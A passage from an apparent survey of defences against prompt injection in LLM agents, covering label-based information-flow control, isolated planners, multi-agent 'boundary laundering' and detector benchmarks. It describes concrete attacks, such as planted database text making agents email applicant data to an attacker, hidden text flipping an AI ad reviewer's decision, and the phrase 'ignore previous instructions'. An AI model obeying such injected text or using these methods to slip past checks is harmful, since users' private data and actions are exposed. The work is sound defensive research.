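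Garby and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in CaMeL, an agent design in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels while the program runs. They also found a leak in how CaMeL handles errors. When a program fails, CaMeL shows the model the error message and asks for a new program, which starts with clean labels even though the message may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages to limit the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

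The LLMbda language stops a program as soon as a branch that depends on a secret tries to write to a public conversation. An observer who notices that the program stopped can still infer that the secret was true. But the program has then ended, whereas in CaMeL an attacker could repeat this kind of leak as often as needed to extract a secret bit by bit.

The main theorem about LLMbda is a form of non-interference that allows for this remaining leak and for the randomness of language models. A program that queries a model has a probability for each possible output, and if these add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the program never finishes. By the theorem, if two inputs look the same to an observer, the two sets of output probabilities, as the observer sees them, are "compatible". This means that there is a single set of probabilities, totalling at most 1, that is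 at least as large as both for every output.

The observer can therefore learn about the secret only from runs that fail to finish. If every run finishes, the two sets are identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two probabilities that a run doesn't finish. For example, if these are 2% and 4%, the distance is at most 0.03.

The theorem holds for any text the model produces, and Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It applies only to programs written in their language, LLMbda, so it does not carry over to Microsoft's or GitHub's agents. They also tested an LLMbda agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the bank simulated in the same language. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, the agent succeeded in 30 of 48 attempts without ever treating untrusted data as trusted. This suggests that strict tracking need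 not make an agent useless, though sixteen tasks in a simulated bank are a narrow test.

Non-interference is harder to establish for an agent whose inner workings the defender cannot control. *PACE* (2026) considers a defender who can only inspect and block tool calls. The paper defines a version of non-interference in which changing a secret changes the agent's visible output by at most a small amount δ. It uses this definition as a standard for comparison but does not claim to meet it.

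### What the guarantee depends on

Kolluri and colleagues say that label-based policies provably eliminate prompt injection attacks, provided the labels and policies are correct. The software must also check every tool call, and the checking code must have no relevant bugs, but each of these conditions can fail independently.

If a label is wrong, the check can approve an attack even when it works as designed. An attacker's instructions satisfy trusted action if their source is labelled "trusted", and a leaked secret can satisfy permitted flow if its reader set includes someone who should not see it.

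Some labels are assumptions about whom to trust. Costa and colleagues treat the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted, whereas *PACE* assumes that an attacker can write the tool descriptions. The difference matters to anyone who installs an MCP server from an unknown supplier, because under Costa and colleagues' labels, instructions hidden in a tool's description would enter the conversation as trusted text.

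Attempts to make labels less restrictive can make them wrong. A method that estimates which sources influenced an output may miss one, and *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that such precise tracking remains hard. Costa and colleagues mention upgrading a document to "trusted" after a detector has found no injection in it. The guarantee for that document then depends on the detector's accuracy.

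If the software leaves some tool calls unchecked, a hijacked agent can use those tools instead. An agent barred from opening a pull request could upload the same files with a shell command. Santos-Grueiro therefore places the check at the last point before an action takes effect, and also applies it to repeated and scheduled calls. Otherwise, an attacker who cannot choose an action might still make the agent perform it twice.

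Microsoft would also use a tool's MCP annotations when the tool has no policy of its own. A tool that only reads data and has no contact with the outside world could always run. A tool that reads from the outside world could run if all its arguments are public, and a destructive tool might always need the user's approval. This would cover many tools with little work, but a tool would escape the check if its server wrongly described it as harmless.

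Correct labels and a sensible policy can still fail to protect an agent if the code that enforces them has a bug. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's rules are defined only by its Python code, which is hard to audit, and report unexpected behaviour in how it passes labels on. An attacker who finds such a bug may be able to exploit it every time, whereas a trick that fools a model may work only sometimes. Garby and colleagues addressed this by proving that their own interpreter matches the formal rules, a much higher standard than most software meets.

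Finally, the policy may not express what the user wants. *SPA* (2026) describes systems with detailed rules for individual tools. Such rules can express restrictions that simple labels cannot, but the guarantee then depends on each rule being correct and complete. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, the policy allowed some of the attacker's goals. One was to create a calendar event without participants, which leaks nothing but clutters the user's calendar. Another was to make the agent recommend a particular place to the user, which the policy did not block because it involved no forbidden tool call.

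A check on tool calls also cannot make an agent complete a task it has left undone. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs a model to write an empty summary. If the agent sends that summary to the right person, no private data leaks, but the attacker has kept the recipient from learning what was in the emails.

Even a call based entirely on trusted data can be a mistake. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description, which was hidden from it because it was untrusted. The call complied with the policy because the agent had used only trusted amounts and dates, but these were not enough to determine whether the payment was suspicious.

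## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The planner is the part of an agent that decides which tool to call next. In the agents described so far, the planner is a language model that also reads every tool result. One email from a stranger therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted, and from then on the trusted action rule blocks every consequential call.

This happens even when the email doesn't affect the decision. Suppose Alex asks an agent to forward the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. Alex has already chosen the action and the recipient, but the rule blocks the Slack message because the agent requests it after reading the emails.

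The way out is to build a planner that can forward the emails without reading them.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and the design assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between the two models and runs the tools.

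If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant goes through these steps:

1. The controller sends the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email and gives the result the name $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
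4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the summary.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only write text. That text ends up in $VAR2, which the privileged model never reads. Willison allowed an exception for when the quarantined model only has to sort text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

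The split prevents an attacker from adding tool calls, but the attacker can still influence the text that a planned call sends. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email and also has access to the user's private notes. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes in the reply, which the assistant then sends as planned. Because the reply inherits the notes' label, a permitted-flow check can stop it.

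Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary in step 4 also reaches the user, so an attacker could use it to persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

### Hiding only what would taint the conversation

Costa and colleagues combined the two-model design with labels in a planner called FIDES. They started from a simpler "variable passing" planner, which stores every tool result in a new variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call. Just before the tool runs, the software expands the variable by replacing its name with the stored content.

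A planner that hides everything also hides harmless data that could help the model. FIDES hides a piece of data only if showing it would raise the label of the conversation. If the conversation has the label ℓ_c and the data has the label ℓ, FIDES creates a variable exactly when

ℓ ⋢ ℓ_c.

If the data may flow into the conversation, FIDES applies the same test to each of its parts. For example, if a list of emails has trusted dates but untrusted subjects and bodies, the model receives the dates, with variable names in place of the rest, and the conversation stays trusted. If the conversation is already untrusted, new untrusted data appears in full, because hiding it would gain nothing.

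In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid data from the planner only if it was untrusted. Private data stayed visible, so the policy checks alone had to prevent leaks. They also marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company can't label its data this way because it has no list of future attacks.

When the planner calls a tool, the decision and each argument can have different labels. In Alex's forwarding task, the decision to send a message and the recipient are trusted, while the emails are untrusted. If the developer requires trust only for the decision and the recipient, the agent can forward text that it has never read. The emails also keep their reader sets, so the software can check whether the colleague is allowed to see them.

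FIDES gives the planner two ways to use the content of a variable. The tool `inspect` puts the content into the conversation, which then takes on the variable's label. The tool `query_llm` sends a question and one or more variables to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the conversation's label and the labels of the variables in the query, so a summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted.

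A planner that isn't given the rules may taint its conversation unnecessarily. In one Slack test, the user had named the channel, but the planner fetched the list of channels anyway and lost its trusted label. Kolluri and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes in Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Prudentia gives its planner the label of the conversation and the policy of each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why this is necessary and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. Prudentia relies on prompting for this, so the model can still make bad decisions. These make the agent less useful but not less secure, because the same code still checks its tool calls.

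### Answers of a fixed type

Sometimes the planner needs information about an email before it can continue. A free-text answer would be dangerous, because the quarantined model could copy the attacker's instructions into it. FIDES therefore lets the planner specify the form of the answer. Constrained decoding enforces this form by preventing the model from producing any token that would violate it. *SPA* describes a similar arrangement, in which the quarantined model must return only a single structured object.

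An answer chosen from n possible answers can carry at most log₂ n bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Free text has no such limit. Whatever an attacker writes in the email, it can at most change a yes-or-no answer from one value to the other, and neither value can contain an instruction.

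FIDES records this limit in the label. It orders types by how much they can carry,

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string,

where "bool" is a yes-or-no value and "enum" is a choice from a fixed list. A label then becomes a pair (ℓ, μ) of a security label and a type, and the software computes the join of each part separately. A yes-or-no answer about a stranger's email has the label ((untrusted, public), bool), while a free-text answer has ((untrusted, public), string). Both are untrusted, but a policy can now make an exception for the yes-or-no answer and let the planner act on it. This is a form of endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. A policy can also use the type to release a small amount of information about a secret.

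The label does not show how many answers it covers. The join of two "bool" types is "bool", so ten yes-or-no answers have the same type as one, although together they can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. A developer who wants to limit how much an attacker can communicate over a whole task has to count the questions separately.

Even a yes-or-no answer can be all an attacker needs. The scam page that Unit 42 found contained hidden text meant to turn an AI ad reviewer's rejection into an approval. Restricting the answer's type limits how far untrusted text can redirect the agent, but the harm depends on what the agent does with the answer.

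Limiting an agent's input to short text restricts an attacker much less than limiting it to a yes or no. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a proposal to let a coding agent read outside documentation only as a formal description, with names of at most 30 characters. He points out that an attacker could choose the name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, a reference to the file-deletion command `rm -rf`. Thirty characters drawn from lower-case letters and the underscore can carry up to about 143 bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no.

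Costa and colleagues did not test constrained decoding because most tasks in the benchmark didn't need it, so their results do not show how well the exception works. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that the exception is hard to audit, because someone reviewing a run cannot tell whether a small answer that passed the policy was harmless or a real leak.

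### Three mail tasks

Costa and colleagues compare the planners on three requests. Under their strict policy, a tool call counts as safe only if the model generated it from trusted inputs. They treat all emails as untrusted.

| Request | Planner that reads everything | Variables only | Variables and a quarantined model | FIDES with typed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send the top three emails to someone on Slack | breaks the policy | completes it safely | completes it safely | completes it safely |
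| Summarise the top three emails and send the summary on Slack | breaks the policy | has to open the emails, which breaks the policy | completes it safely | completes it safely |
| Create a calendar event if one of the top three emails asks for a meeting | breaks the policy if there is a request | has to open the emails, which breaks the policy | has to open the emails, which breaks the policy | completes it if the policy accepts a yes-or-no answer |

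The planner can forward the emails without seeing their contents. It calls `read_emails`, receives the variable name `#read_emails_0`, and passes that name to `send_message`. It makes the same two calls whatever the emails contain.

A model has to read the emails to summarise them. If the planner reads them, the conversation becomes untrusted before the message is sent. If the quarantined model reads them instead, the planner receives the name of a second variable, which holds the summary, and uses that name to send it. The emails can still distort the summary, but they cannot change the recipient or add another message.

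Creating the event is harder because the planner has to know whether anyone asked for a meeting. The answer from the quarantined model is in a variable, and the planner cannot decide what to do next without looking at it. FIDES solves the problem in five calls:

1. Read the three emails into a variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and allow only yes or no.
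3. Inspect the answer.
4. If it is yes, ask the quarantined model to extract the event's details in the format that the calendar expects.
5. Create the event from the variable that holds these details.

This plan still breaks the strict policy, because the conversation contains an untrusted value after the third call. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to hijack a model, so they relax the policy to accept it.

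The one-bit limit covers only the decision to create the event. The event's date and participants come from the email, and the planner never sees them. If a stranger wrote the email, the stranger chose whom to invite, so the calendar tool needs its own rule about participants.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

The three requests illustrate a distinction that Costa and colleagues define precisely. Let D be the set of possible states of the data at the start of a task. For each state d in D, let S(d) be the set of sequences, each made up of tool calls and a final answer, that complete the task. The task is data-independent if

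⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. Otherwise the task is data-dependent. For this to fit the forwarding task, two calls have to count as the same if they pass the same variable, even when its content differs.

Forwarding is data-independent, and so is summarising, but only if the planner can call a quarantined model. Creating the event is data-dependent, because the right sequence includes a calendar call only in some cases.

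Costa and colleagues sorted all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo this way. Their percentages correspond to 26 tasks that need only variables, 51 that also need a quarantined model, and 20 that are data-dependent. Sixteen of the data-dependent tasks are in the banking and Slack environments. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. An agent that does this with an untrusted file behaves just as it would in a successful injection, and labels cannot distinguish the two.

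Typed answers help with data-dependent tasks only if the planner can list the possible answers in advance. Whether an email requests a meeting, for example, is a yes-or-no question. But if a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner can't list the possible answers, because an item could be almost anything.

### Planning first or planning step by step

FIDES chooses one tool call at a time, whereas in CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, the privileged model writes a complete program before the agent reads any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The model writes the program in Python from the user's request and descriptions of the tools. An interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model when the program requires it, and tracks where each value came from. Before a tool call, the interpreter can check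 whether the arguments' origins and permitted readers satisfy a policy.

A simplified CaMeL program for the calendar task might look like this:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
if ask_quarantined("Is there a meeting request?", emails):
    details = ask_quarantined("Extract the event details", emails)
    set_event(details)
```

The planner never receives the answer to the question in the second line. That answer determines whether the interpreter runs the last two lines. An attacker who writes one of the emails can influence whether those lines run, but cannot add a line to the program. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

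A program written in advance can therefore complete some data-dependent tasks, as long as the planner foresees every case and writes a branch for it. It cannot complete a task whose steps appear only in the data, such as working through the to-do list. *Twin Agent* (2026) likewise argues that plan-first designs in general cannot use information that emerges during the run unless the system allows new planning or some limited feedback.

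A CaMeL program also has to process tool results that the planner has never seen, so the planner needs a description of their format, such as whether a search returns a list of names or a table with a column for names. Ordinary agents can look at the first result and adapt to its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format of every result to their benchmarks' tool descriptions before agents using CaMeL could do reasonably well. This takes some work, but developers only have to do it once for each tool.

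FIDES avoids part of this problem because its planner receives the trusted parts of each result before it chooses the next call. Kolluri and colleagues point out that the planner can also read a variable's contents and let them taint the conversation, which CaMeL's planner cannot do. This can be reasonable at the end of a task, when the agent only has to report to the user. But if the planner relies on typed answers, the quarantined model has to reduce everything it has read to those answers. If the only answer returned is whether an email requests a meeting, the planner will not receive the information that the same email cancels another one.

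Garby and colleagues criticise FIDES and CaMeL for building the split between two models into the architecture. The security proof for FIDES covers only one fixed loop, and CaMeL, which runs whatever program the model writes, has no comparable proof. Their own language, LLMbda, leaves the split to the programmer. The command `fork` makes a temporary copy of the conversation for one step and then discards it, and `clear` empties a conversation. A program can open a stranger's email in a copy, extract a value and continue in the original conversation, which stays trusted. The extracted value remains untrusted, and treating it as trusted requires an explicit `endorse` command that a reviewer can find in the code.

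### Agents that operate a screen

Planning in advance seems hardest for agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally takes a new screenshot after every action, but a planner working in advance would have to write a program without knowing which windows are open or where the buttons are.

In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to this setting. In the CaMeL version, the planner writes one long program with branches for the situations it expects. A quarantined model that can interpret images looks at the screen while the program runs. Each part of the program follows the same pattern:

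1. Observe: ask the quarantined model to describe the screen.
2. Verify: ask a model to compare the description with an expected state, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The interpreter chooses a branch according to the result.
3. Act: find the right element on the screen, then click or type.

The resulting programs average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for the AgentDojo programs. About half of a typical program consists of alternatives that a given run never uses.

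Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. On 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, the agent completed 35 with the observe-verify-act pattern and 11 without it. The isolated agent, with five attempts at each task, completed 62 (57%) of the 109 automatically checked tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation.

These figures are optimistic because they count a task as completed if any attempt succeeds. A real user would need a way to identify the successful attempt, and the failed ones could leave changes behind. On the first attempt, the isolated agent completed only 31 of the 109 tasks. Still, many people would have expected an agent that plans without seeing the screen to fail almost every time. Results depended more on the planner than on the model that looked at the screen, so better planners should improve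 them.

The FIDES version did about as well as CaMeL on the 60 tasks, completing 67% in five attempts compared with 65%. But it calls the planner again at every step with the full history. Foerster and colleagues put its token use at 29.6 times that of an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. The difference is especially large when a task takes many clicks.

Isolating the planner protects an agent less when it clicks on a screen than when it calls email tools. A tool such as `send_message` has a clear meaning, so a developer can write a policy for it. A click can open a menu or delete a file, depending on where it lands, so Foerster and colleagues used no policies. An attacker still cannot add steps to the program, but can display a fake cookie banner that leads the agent to follow an existing branch to the wrong website.

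### Teams of agents

A planner can also receive untrusted text from another agent. In many systems, a main agent divides a task among specialised agents and calls each as if it were a tool. Each specialised agent treats the main agent's message as a request from its user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without policies on tool calls. They asked the main agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants, and they planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the applicant data to an outside address. The database agent returned the text to the main agent as a variable, and neither agent's planner read it. The main agent's program inserted the summary into a message to the notification agent, with a request to send it to Julie. The notification agent's planner read the whole message as a trusted request and wrote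 a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed the data to the attacker.

Every agent had followed its own plan, but the text had lost its untrusted status as it passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that it can happen in any such team with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, if users can make requests in which one agent's result becomes part of another agent's instructions.

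The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two separate channels, one for an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and one for variables, which the planner can use only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and it preserves the variables' labels when they pass to another agent. In the example, the main agent would have to send the instruction "send the provided content to Julie" and put the summary in a variable.

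Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo split among several agents, with 949 attack scenarios for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of scenarios without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were too weak to test the defence on that model.

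The separate channels reduce task completion only slightly beyond the reduction from using CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a main agent delegates work to four others, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the difference was less than one point.

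## How detectors and sanitisers decide

A detector can be added without changing the agent, whereas labels and isolated planners require a developer to rebuild the agent or at least write code for each of its tools. The detector examines text before it reaches the model, or the model's output before it reaches the tools, and estimates whether an attack is under way. Most detectors compute a score and flag the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

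### Patterns and trained classifiers

The simplest detectors search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the search patterns of an open-source tool, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told a model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections without such words. Munirathinam is the tool's only developer, and nobody else seems to have repeated the test.

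A trained classifier learns from examples instead. Meta's PromptGuard started from mDeBERTa, a small language model that scores text rather than writing it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that PromptGuard has 86 million parameters and detects two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and indirect injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that Protect AI's detector and PIGuard were built the same way. All three learned from mixtures of harmless text and known attacks. Many attacks resemble one another, so a classifier can recognise a new one even if the attacker has changed the wording.

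Detectors can also mistake harmless text for an attack. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test of harmless inputs containing words such as "ignore". Four open-source classifiers, including PromptGuard and Protect AI's, scored below 60% on this test, where guessing would score 50%. The same work produced PIGuard, a detector trained to raise fewer of these false alarms.

These classifiers receive the text but not the user's request. An email containing "please delete the old draft" gets the same score whether or not the user told the agent to follow the email's instructions.

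Long documents cause another problem, because small classifiers can read only a short passage at a time. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) split long texts into segments and counted a text as malicious if the classifier flagged any segment, so each extra segment added another chance of a false alarm. Protect AI's detector flagged 1% of clean texts in three of the paper's four collections of short texts, but 13% and 22% in the two collections of long documents.

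A developer can also check the agent after it has read the text. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) combines a newer version of PromptGuard with AlignmentCheck, which examines the agent's written reasoning for signs that untrusted text has influenced it.

### Asking a language model to find the injection

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, gave the job to a general-purpose language model. Their sanitiser handles each tool result as follows:

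1. It asks the model whether the text contains an injected instruction.
2. If so, it asks the model to copy out the injection.
3. It builds a search pattern from the copied words, allowing any characters between them, and deletes the matching text.
4. It passes the rest to the agent.

The pattern has to be loose because models often change spaces or punctuation when they copy text. But a loose pattern can also delete harmless text between two of the words.

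Recognising an injected instruction and resisting it are different abilities, so a model that injections can hijack can still work as a sanitiser. When GPT-4.1 ran the agent without a defence, at least one of four standard attacks worked for 55% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo. As a sanitiser, GPT-4.1 missed only 0.13% of the contaminated tool results. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap with newer models and web pages. In 74% of the cases where one of fifteen models had followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

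Deleting the injection also lets the agent continue the user's task. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 64% to 72% with GPT-4.1 as the sanitiser, and to 76% with o4-mini. *SpanGuard* (2026) describes DataFilter, a model trained specifically to delete injections, which takes the user's request into account when deciding what to remove.

### A hidden test instruction

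Another method detects injected instructions by using a model that is vulnerable to them. The detector gives a separate model an instruction such as "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text", followed by the document. The key is a random string that the attacker cannot know. If the model repeats the key, the detector treats the document as clean. If it doesn't, something in the document has probably distracted the model from its instruction.

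This test stops working if the model is good at ignoring injections. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how well the test separates clean inputs from attacked ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The test scored 0.98 with Gemma2-2B, a small model that is easy to hijack, but 0.5 with Qwen3-8B, which repeated the key even when the input contained an injection.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained the test model to be easier to hijack. Training alternates between two steps. First, an optimiser searches for injections that hijack the application's main model but do not stop the test model from repeating the key. Then the developers adjust the test model so that it fails to repeat the key when given these injections but still repeats it for clean documents. After several rounds, an attacker should find it hard to write text that hijacks the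 main model without also stopping the test model from repeating the key.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel is less effective when the attacker doesn't change the task. For example, if the main model has to decide whether a post is spam, a spammer only needs it to give the wrong answer, and can achieve this with misleading text that contains no instruction.

### A second run without the user's request

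*Ghost in the Agent* removes a suspect source and checks whether the agent would still make the same call. MELON, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), does the reverse, keeping the tool results and removing the user's request. When an attack has succeeded, the agent's next action depends mainly on the attacker's text, so that

P(action | request, history, tool results) ≈ P(action | tool results).

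In a normal run, taking away the request should change what the agent does. MELON tests this at every step:

1. The model chooses its next action as usual.
2. The software also gives the model all the tool results so far, but with a neutral request that should not need any tools, such as a request to summarise them.
3. If the model asks for a tool call in this masked run, the software stores the call.
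4. The software compares each call from the normal run with all the stored calls. If any pair is similar enough, it raises an alarm.

MELON measures similarity by converting each call into a vector of numbers and computing the cosine of the angle between vectors. It has to store the calls because matching calls can occur at different points in the two runs. In the normal run, the model may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, whereas in the masked run it can start the attacker's task immediately.

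A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever the masked run produced a tool call. Zhu and colleagues rejected this rule because many injections work only in the masked run, and in those cases the alarm would interrupt an agent that was working correctly.

The second run roughly doubles the number of model queries. It could also cause false alarms when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, because the masked run may follow them too. AgentDojo's banking tasks include such requests, which labels cannot distinguish from attacks either.

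### Probes on the model's internal activity

A model processes text as long lists of numbers, which can contain information that does not appear in its answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer models only through an online service do not normally provide.

PIShield, by Zou and colleagues, runs the document through an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and takes the internal vector for the last token. A linear classifier then computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries to decide whether the document contains an injected instruction. They trained the classifier on 10,000 clean and 10,000 contaminated texts, and chose the layer at which it was most accurate. The classifier works because training a model to follow instructions also makes it represent text with an instruction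 differently from text without one. PIShield can also protect agents that use other models, including closed ones.

PIShield detects instructions, whether or not they are malicious. Its clean training texts came from Wikipedia and a general collection of task data. Inboxes are full of harmless instructions, such as "send me the figures by Friday", so low error rates on reference texts are little guide to how often PIShield would flag ordinary mail.

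Qin and colleagues' BASIS asks two questions: whether the input contains an injection, and whether the model will follow it. It uses the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. For each head, let S_ins be the attention that the last token gives to the developer's instructions, and S_data the attention it gives to the outside data. BASIS computes

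ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A low ρ means that the head attends mostly to the outside data. One probe uses the ratios from all heads to estimate the probability that an injection exists, and a second estimates the probability that it will succeed. BASIS rejects the input only if both estimates exceed their thresholds.

BASIS avoids many needless refusals. In one test, Qin and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to classify the sentiment of texts that contained injections. Even with the plainest of six instruction templates, 322 of 500 attacks failed. Across the templates, ordinary detectors rejected 86% to 100% of these harmless failed attacks, whereas BASIS rejected at most 12.4%. But BASIS also let through some successful attacks, up to 3.8% of all attempts.

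This trade-off is riskier for an agent than for a sentiment classifier, because the agent keeps the text in its conversation, where an injection that fails at one step might still work at a later one.

### Filters for known secrets

Some filters look for secrets in outgoing text instead of signs of an attack. GitHub's scan of agents' tool calls for access tokens is an example. The filter compares the text with a list of secrets, or with the typical format of a credential, and blocks the call if it finds a match. The check doesn't depend on how an attacker persuaded the agent to send the secret, or on whether an attacker was involved.

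An operator can also plant a canary token, a fake secret that no legitimate task uses. If the token appears in an outgoing message, data has leaked. Munirathinam points out that an attacker who has read a defence's source code would still not know the operator's canary tokens.

These filters find only secrets that they can recognise. If the agent translates a confidential paragraph, summarises it or encodes it as a string of numbers, a search for the original text will not find it. A permitted-flow check would still block the message, because the check does not depend on the wording.

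### Error rates from 2025

Detectors' error rates vary greatly between tests. Shi and colleagues tested detectors on AgentDojo's tool results, while Zou and colleagues used collections of questions, short passages and long documents. Both sets of findings are now mainly of historical interest, but they differ in a way that gives readers reason to be cautious about newer scores too.

| Detector | Shi: clean texts flagged | Shi: attacks missed | Zou: clean texts flagged | Zou: attacks missed |
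| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI | 28.4% | 22.0% | 10.1% | 75.9% |
| PromptGuard | not tested | not tested | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | not tested | not tested | 0.7% | 70.2% |
| PromptArmor | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 45.9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 33.6% | 10.4% |
| PIShield | not tested | not tested | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Liu and colleagues reported that DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of attacks. On AgentDojo it missed almost half of the attacks, and in Zou and colleagues' test it flagged every clean document in both collections of long texts. PromptArmor's miss rate rose from almost zero to 46%. The choice of model may explain part of the increase, since PromptArmor missed 16% of AgentDojo attacks when Shi and colleagues ran it with the older GPT-3.5.

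In both tests, the researchers' own detector performed best. This could happen without any impropriety, because people naturally develop a detector with certain kinds of text in mind. One of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for changes in writing style, had a perfect score on the test set released with it but then caught none of the injections in 30 new business documents.

MELON is harder to compare because it detects successful hijacks rather than contaminated text. Zhu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.32% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using extra prompt wording to strengthen the defence. Shi and colleagues measured 3.18% for MELON alone with GPT-4.1, but they counted an attacker's goal as reached if any one of four attacks succeeded.

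### BrowseSafe++ and current web pages

The best recent evidence on web pages comes from BrowseSafe++, a benchmark published in October 2026 by Chen and colleagues at Purdue University and Perplexity, which runs an AI browser agent. Most earlier benchmarks used attacks that researchers had invented, but 32,187 of the 38,675 attacks in BrowseSafe++ come from live pages that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

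Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million different pages that a classifier had flagged or that contained suspicious phrases. Three language models each judged every page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six votes were that it contained an injection. To protect privacy, they then used language models to rewrite everything on the page except the injection.

Each attacked page has a clean copy that is identical except that it lacks the injection. This prevents a detector from scoring well by learning, for example, that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of website. Every page comes as HTML, Markdown (a simpler text format), an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot.

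Chen and colleagues used these pairs to train a text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, with 0.8 billion parameters. If f(x⁺) is its score for the attacked page and f(x⁻) its score for the clean copy, training minimises

½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)).

The first part penalises wrong classifications. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores higher than its copy by at least about m. In use, the detector reads a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest score.

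The table shows results for the HTML version of 9,175 test pairs. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

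BrowseSafe-Guard, a small, specialised detector, did better than much larger general models. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. But it had trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the test data, while the general models had only a prompt to work from.

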